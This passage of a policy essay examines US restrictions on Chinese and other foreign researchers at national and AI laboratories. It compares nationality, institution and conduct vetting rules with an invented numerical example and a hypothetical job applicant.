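Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea also may not enter the non-public areas of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories. MeriTalk noted that the ban does not cover the department's other laboratories.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that would have limited most student and exchange visas to four years, less time than many doctorates take. Rahman reports in *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students* that a federal judge blocked the rule in September and struck it down on 16 November. AFP reported that the government had appealed against the September order. The four-year limit applied to students of every nationality, but the rule allowed Chinese journalists 90 days at a time and other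 foreign journalists 240.

In spring 2025 the Trump administration deleted about 1,800 international students' records from a federal database, which put their visas at risk. A judge reversed the deletions, according to WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will ‘aggressively’ revoke visas for many Chinese students*.

Early in 2026, managers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, told foreign researchers orally that they could stay no longer than three years. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that reviews would begin with people from "high-risk" countries such as China and finish with Australians, Canadians, New Zealanders and Britons. On 6 March NIST retreated without a court order, and its acting director wrote that there was no ban or time limit. But Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that managers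 had not restored the contracts they had already shortened, and that some researchers were leaving anyway. One quantum company said it would leave Colorado because of the changes.

The Trump administration wants to charge foreign students $70,000 if they seek to work in the United States after graduating, according to PBS News' *How the Trump administration's crackdown on international students could affect the economy* (2026). In Congress, the GATE Act would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories unless the department and the FBI cleared them, Kredo reports in *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). In June, the bill's Senate sponsors said Democrats were blocking their version in committee. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in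 early January.

Before the June order, officials also discussed keeping AI companies' foreign employees away from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

None of these measures offers to readmit a country's researchers if it shares more of its science.

### What a passport reveals

Supporters of nationality bans have a serious security argument. In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese nationals from every national laboratory. Their letter argued that vetting individuals is not enough because the department has too few staff to vet so many people, China hides its scientists' ties to the Communist Party, and Beijing can force even honest scientists to hand over what they learned (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). In the 2025 fiscal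 year, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories, held about 1,300 long research assignments and filled about 2,100 jobs, according to Senator Mike Lee's office (2026).

The first reason supports hiring more vetting staff. The second is a problem for any check on individuals. The third is the hardest to answer, because a clean record does not show how someone will react if police visit their parents.

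The senators rely on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires citizens to assist intelligence work. They say it binds Chinese citizens wherever they live, though the article they have in mind does not mention citizens abroad. The wording probably matters less than what Chinese police do in practice. They have pressured the relatives of overseas critics and could do the same to a scientist's family. So nationality is some evidence of risk.

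Citizenship is an imprecise signal, however, of how much leverage Beijing has over a researcher. That leverage comes from family, property or future plans in China, so an American citizen with parents in Shanghai can be more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Vancouver. A laboratory can ask about such ties directly, but asking only people with Chinese names would be a disguised nationality rule, and worse than an open one.

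This risk also doesn't depend on reciprocity. If China reopened all its academic databases, its police would still have the same power over scientists' relatives.

### Three rules and their mistakes

A vetting rule can fail by refusing harmless people or by admitting someone who will pass on secrets. A nationality rule, which refuses everyone from a named country, stops every leaker from that country but does nothing about leakers with other passports, and almost everyone it refuses is harmless.

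An **institution rule** denies access to people with ties to listed universities or companies. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation plans one for the 2027 fiscal year, which would bar lead researchers from holding posts at restricted organisations or taking money from them. Such a rule is easy to apply, and a researcher can comply by giving up the tie. But if it counts past ties, it penalises people for the university they chose at 18. It also misses anyone an intelligence service recruits from an unlisted university.

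Under a **conduct rule**, access depends on what each researcher has done: whether they declared their posts and funding, and whether they have broken any rules. Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, set out this approach in 2021, calling for clear disclosure rules and rejecting investigations based on race or ethnicity. Aiken and colleagues add that nobody should suffer for past collaborations that were legal, and even encouraged, at the time. Under such a rule, a careless error on a form can be treated as deception, and people who hide their ties well escape notice.

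An invented example shows how the mistakes compare. Suppose 1,000 people from a closed state apply for jobs, and five of them would pass on secrets. Two hundred of the applicants, including two of those five, studied at listed universities. Conduct checks wrongly reject 2% of the harmless applicants. The table shows the conduct rule with good checks and with poor checks.

| Rule | Harmless people refused | Leakers hired |
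|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 995 | 0 |
| Institution | 198 | 3 |
| Conduct, if checks catch three leakers | 20 | 2 |
| Conduct, if checks catch one leaker | 20 | 4 |

If the checks are good, replacing the conduct rule with a nationality rule stops two more leakers and refuses 975 more harmless people, or nearly 490 for each leaker. If the senators are right that China hides ties well and the checks are poor, the ratio falls to about 240 for each leaker. A nationality rule is justified only if one leak does more damage than losing hundreds of good researchers, which could be true of a job with access to a frontier model's weights but is hard to believe of most jobs.

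Laboratories can limit the damage any one leaker can do instead of refusing more people. Just Security proposes vetting that becomes stricter as access becomes more sensitive. For most staff, the company would check only immigration status and government lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would face questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. Those who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. The company would also log staff conversations with its internal models.

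State privacy law is an obstacle to companies running counterintelligence checks on applicants. California requires employers who commission certain background reports to tell applicants about the inquiry and let them request a copy. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could do the sensitive part of the check and send the company only a recommendation.

A conduct rule can catch cases like that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google who copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly setting up a company in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Supporters of a nationality rule can fairly say that it would have kept Ding out, but Google could have looked for both the uploads and the undeclared company. Such checks can be slow, however, and Google took about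 19 months to notice the copying.

### One applicant

Suppose a 30-year-old Chinese citizen applies to an American frontier laboratory to join a team that studies how models reason. The applicant has a first degree in mathematics from Beihang University in Beijing, which does a lot of defence research and is on American and Canadian lists. They then earned a doctorate in Toronto, interned at Alibaba for one summer, and have published all their papers with code. Their parents live in Wuhan.

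Under a nationality rule, the laboratory would reject the applicant. If the rule exists to enforce reciprocity, they can get in only when Beijing changes its policy, and their own publishing won't bring that about. They could instead become a Canadian citizen, and a rule based on current citizenship would then admit them, even though their parents would still be in Wuhan and the risk of pressure would be the same.

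Under an institution rule, the result depends on how the rule is written. The applicant would be accepted under a rule that counts only current ties, like Canada's. A rule that counts past study would exclude them because of Beihang, and perhaps also because of the summer at Alibaba. A school classmate who studied the same mathematics at an unlisted university, and whose parents live on the same street, would get the job.

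Under a conduct rule, the laboratory checks that the applicant has declared the internship and has no hidden post or funding. If so, it hires them and lets them study unreleased models on its own computers, which log their activity and prevent them from copying the weights. Nationality still matters in some cases. The laboratory would need a licence to share some controlled technology with the applicant, and would have to keep them away from that work until the licence was granted. American arms rules also include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security advises keeping such staff out of tests that try to get weapons information from a model. If someone later put pressure on the applicant's parents in Wuhan, the laboratory might never hear of it, but the applicant could pass on only what they had seen.

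Suppose the other finalist is an American citizen, born in Ohio, with a degree from an unlisted university and an undeclared consulting contract with a Chinese AI company. The nationality and institution rules both admit this person, and only the conduct rule gives the laboratory a chance of finding the contract.
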